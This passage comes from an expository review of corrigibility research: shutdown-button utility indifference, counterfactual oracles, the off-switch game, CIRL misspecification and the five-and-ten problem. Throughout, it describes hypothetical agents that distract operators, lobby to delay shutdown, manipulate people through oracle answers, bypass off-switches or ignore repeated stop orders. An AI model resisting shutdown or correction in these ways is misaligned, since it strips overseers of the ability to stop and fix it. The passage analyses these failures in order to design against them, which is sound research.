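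They therefore add a correction to U_S, which depends on the first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N given no press, after a] − E[U_S given a press, after a]

Here E means expected value. The correction replaces the utility the agent expects from shutting down with the utility it would have expected without a press. The expected utility of action a is then E[U_N given no press, after a], whether or not anyone presses the button.

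Their example is an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery. We can add some numbers:

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Value if someone presses | Chance of a press | Expected value without correction | Expected value with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ordinary software | 100 | −1,000 | 30% | −230 | 100 |
| Write software that stops the machines on shutdown | 99 | 0 | 30% | 69.3 | 99 |
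| Write ordinary software and distract the operators | 98 | −1,000 | 1% | 87.0 | 98 |

Without the correction, the agent distracts the operators. With it, a press after writing ordinary software is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100, the same as no press, so the agent writes the ordinary software. It won't give up 2 units to prevent a press, but it also won't give up 1 unit to make sure the machines can stop.

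Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press the button, until someone presses it. After a press, the agent switches to U_S, because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief". They prove that an agent acts as if an event were impossible if the agent can't influence whether the event happens and gets a constant reward whenever it does. This can be useful. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to anyone with a wristband. A person checks only 1% of guests, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. If it earns rewards only for guests whom a person checks, it acts as if a person will check everyone, and gives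 wristbands only to guests it believes are adults.

The agent with the button can still predict a press accurately, but it gives that case no weight when it chooses its first action. A ranked list of measures or an infinitesimal probability would give the case some weight, but only enough to break ties. The agent would write the safer software if it gave up nothing by doing so, but not if it had to give up 1 unit.

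For the agent to choose the safer software, the designer has to give the press case a positive real weight. Suppose the press case counts for 1%, whatever the agent does. The three actions are then worth 89, 98.01 and 87.02, so the agent writes the safer software and leaves the operators alone. It is still unclear how large the weight should be. Soares and colleagues ask how much an agent should devote to preserving its ability to shut down. They warn against preserving it "at all costs", because the agent could waste vast resources checking it again and again.

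### When the agent can cause or foresee the press

Conditioning on "no press" creates another problem if the agent can influence when the button is pressed. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Given no press, the coin landed heads, so the expected utility of building the arm is 10. An agent like this might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes.

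The ratio formula works here, so none of the four repairs changes the answer. We could instead ask what would happen if something outside the agent's control kept the button from being pressed. The coin would still be fair, and building the arm would be worth only 5. Soares and colleagues suggest counterfactual reasoning as a possible solution but don't develop it.

The formula fails if the agent becomes certain of a press, because "no press" then has probability zero. Armstrong noticed this in 2010 and recommended tying the explosion to a quantum measurement whose outcome the AI couldn't predict.

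Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, ran into the problem in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car made before people press a button to end petrol production, −2 for each one made afterwards, and 1 for each electric car at any time. People press the button after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them. The agent predicts perfectly, so just before the press it assigns probability zero to the button not being pressed, which leaves an expected value in its calculation undefined. When Holtman had the simulator use 0 for that value, the agent lobbied to delay the press. Holtman notes that no other constant would have worked either.

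A Popper function or a fallback measure could supply the missing value by specifying what would follow if the agent were certain of the press and it didn't happen. But the designer would have to choose an explanation for why it didn't happen, such as a broken button or a change of mind. The agent has a reason to make the press certain if the future under that explanation is too attractive, and a reason to avoid that certainty if it is too unattractive.

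Holtman's own correction avoids the condition. When the button is pressed, it compares what the agent could expect from then on under its old goal and under its new one. Holtman proves that a design based on this meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in a large class of non-hostile environments. But it doesn't entirely solve the problem of the arm. In the simulation, the agent built the arm and gambled whenever its chance of winning was at least 50%, while the earlier design did so even at 30%. Holtman suggests making the arm costly to build, so that the agent would gamble without it.

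### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world, since a forecast that a share price will rise may make it rise, and a capable oracle might use its answers to manipulate people. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that removes the incentive to manipulate. Occasionally an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its best answer is therefore the expected outcome given that nobody reads it.

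This condition has positive probability, so ordinary conditioning is enough, but the answer may be wrong for people who read it. In an experiment, a small network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden, the network should forecast 6, but publishing that forecast changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

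If erasures never happened, the oracle's reward would always be zero, so every answer would earn the same reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this kind of freedom in choosing an answer as a security problem, because hidden influences could alter an AI's answers.

In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model. The variant resembles a Popper function because the designer specifies what would follow from an event that won't happen.

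The designer still has to decide what would happen if an answer went unread. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may answer as if they will read the second one's reply. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also concludes that safety depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it and how several oracles interact.

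### A robot that lets people switch it off

Indifference removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead try to give the agent a reason to accept shutdown, by making it uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The payoff for being off is 0.

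Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4. If the person knows the true value and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 8, because the person prevents the bad outcome. In general, waiting beats the next best option by the smaller of the expected benefit from the good case (8 here) and the expected harm from the bad case (4 here). This advantage is positive only if the robot gives both cases positive probability.

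A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks that people mistakenly press the switch 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5, so it bypasses the switch. This can be the right choice. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

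These incentives are reliable only if the robot's beliefs about people's goals are reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. They leave the problem of errors in the robot's model for later work.

### When the true goal has probability zero

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies such errors. In CIRL, a robot tries to learn a person's goal from their behaviour. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. A safe plan is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot think the risky plan is worth 2 or 54.

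The faulty robot can learn from the person's orders which of its two values applies, but the risky plan looks better than the safe one either way. It also looks better than shutting down, which is worth 0, so the robot ignores a shutdown order too. The loss of 50 happens in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Neither plan can yield more than 2, so the expected result is negative whatever orders the person gives.

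The faulty robot gives probability zero to the goal under which the risky plan is worth −50. Suppose it believes people order it to stop with probability 0.99 when a plan is harmful and 0.01 when it is good. Each independent stop order then multiplies the odds of the harmful case by 99:

| Stop orders | Probability of harm, starting at zero | Probability of harm, starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
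| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 49% |
| 4 | 0 | 99% |

With a prior of zero for harm, the robot treats every order as another human mistake. With the small positive prior, it stops after the third order. If the robot considers values of 2 and 54 equally likely when the plan isn't harmful, a harmless plan is worth 28 on average, and stopping becomes better once the probability of harm passes 28/78, or about 36%. But if the robot treats repeated orders as copies of one mistake, it counts them only once, and the probability of harm stays at 0.01%.

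A positive prior may also not be enough for the robot to identify the true goal if people's actions don't distinguish it from another one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling. For example, an action might be the single best choice under the true goal but tied for best with one other action under another goal. A perfectly rational person is then twice as likely to choose it under the true goal, so seeing it raises the robot's belief in that goal from 1/2 to only 2/3.

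A fallback measure wouldn't help Carey's robot. The robot's model allows for occasional human mistakes, so a stop order never has probability zero and the robot never switches to the fallback. If the model ruled out human mistakes, a stop order would have probability zero under every goal the robot considered, and a single order could make it switch to a fallback that included the true goal. The designer would still have to specify how likely a wrong goal is compared with a human mistake.

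A small positive real prior is simpler, but the designer can give one only to goals that someone has thought of. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain that an agent loses a guarantee about its predictions if it leaves out the true hypothesis. If the agent assigns prior probability p to a hypothesis, its total prediction loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 20 bits for a prior of one in a million. If p is zero, there is no such limit, and the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever.

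Carey also considers a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and afterwards acts independently only if its model predicted people's orders well. Like Ortoleva's threshold, this can detect a bad model even when nothing the model rules out has happened. But if the model treats two different actions as the same and the robot always performs the worse one, the robot could predict every order perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

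Carey therefore recommends a small, carefully checked module that shuts the robot down when someone orders it to. In the example, the person can order the safe plan and then order a shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the robot may avoid the situation in which the module works. A simple form of indifference prevents this if avoidance leaves the robot worse off, but not if it brings a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the shutdown button.

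### Choosing between five dollars and ten

An agent may also know what it will do before it has finished comparing its options. In the "five-and-ten" problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it can work out that it will take the $5, then "takes the $10" has probability zero, and the expected value of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. If the software fills in a low number, the agent takes the $5 and its prediction comes true. It never sees what would have happened if it had taken the $10, so nothing corrects the mistake.

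Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can make the same mistake using logic instead of probability. Their agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 is better, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about S can also prove S. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

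In the probabilistic version, a Popper function can assign probability 1 to getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10. The agent then prefers the $10, so it can't consistently predict that it will take the $5. But the axioms also allow a probability of 0, which would keep the agent taking the $5. Regular conditional probability doesn't determine this value either, because its averaging requirement multiplies the value by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero.

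*edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses the idea behind trembles. If the agent has any positive probability of taking the $10, the ratio formula gives the right value, and the post proves that the agent still takes the $10 in the limit.

A comment on the post describes a case where this fails. One part of an agent chooses between getting 0 and passing control to a second part, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second part may settle for 1/2 if, in the trembles, the first part tends to choose 0 whenever the second would choose 1. In the limit the first part never chooses 0, but that possibility still affects the second part's choice. Using an infinitesimal probability or a fallback measure also doesn't settle what else would be true if the agent did something it was certain not to do.

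### Trying the action or cutting its causes

Conditional probabilities can mislead an agent even when the ratio formula works. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that must choose between $5 and $10, and that will take the $10 only if cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the $10, it is almost certainly damaged. If damage costs $50, the expected value of taking the $10 is about −$40, so the agent takes the $5. The conditional probability is correct, but taking the $10 wouldn't cause the damage.

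With forced exploration, the agent occasionally takes an action at random. It might take the $10 this way in 1% of similar choices and see the result. The agent mustn't be able to predict these trials, because it could then treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which exploration still misleads. Someone applying for a job as a security guard might profit from a random theft that nobody could predict, but an interviewer who could foresee a policy of stealing wouldn't hire them. Exploration also doesn't help with actions too dangerous to try even once.

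Causal counterfactuals don't require a trial. We draw a graph of what causes what, cut the arrows leading into the agent's action, set the action to "take the $10", and follow its effects. This never divides by the action's probability, and it doesn't treat the action as evidence of cosmic rays. But someone has to supply the graph, and it isn't obvious how to represent an action produced by many transistors as a single point in it. A simplified graph could also leave out the fact that some choices require more computation than others and might overheat the machine.

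The method also has trouble when another agent runs the same program. Suppose two identical agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cutting the causes of one agent's action leaves the other agent's action unchanged. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so both agents defect and get 1. But identical agents must make the same choice, so each would have gotten 2 by cooperating. Many decision theorists consider defection rational, while Soares and Fallenstein argue for cooperation.

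When an agent is choosing whether to take a bill from a table, the causal method seems better than exploration, because the effects are easy to model and the agent can learn them without making a deliberate mistake. A Popper function could store the results as conditional probabilities, even for actions the agent is certain not to take. But it couldn't determine which facts to hold fixed when imagining a different action, which is what people disagree about in the case of identical agents.
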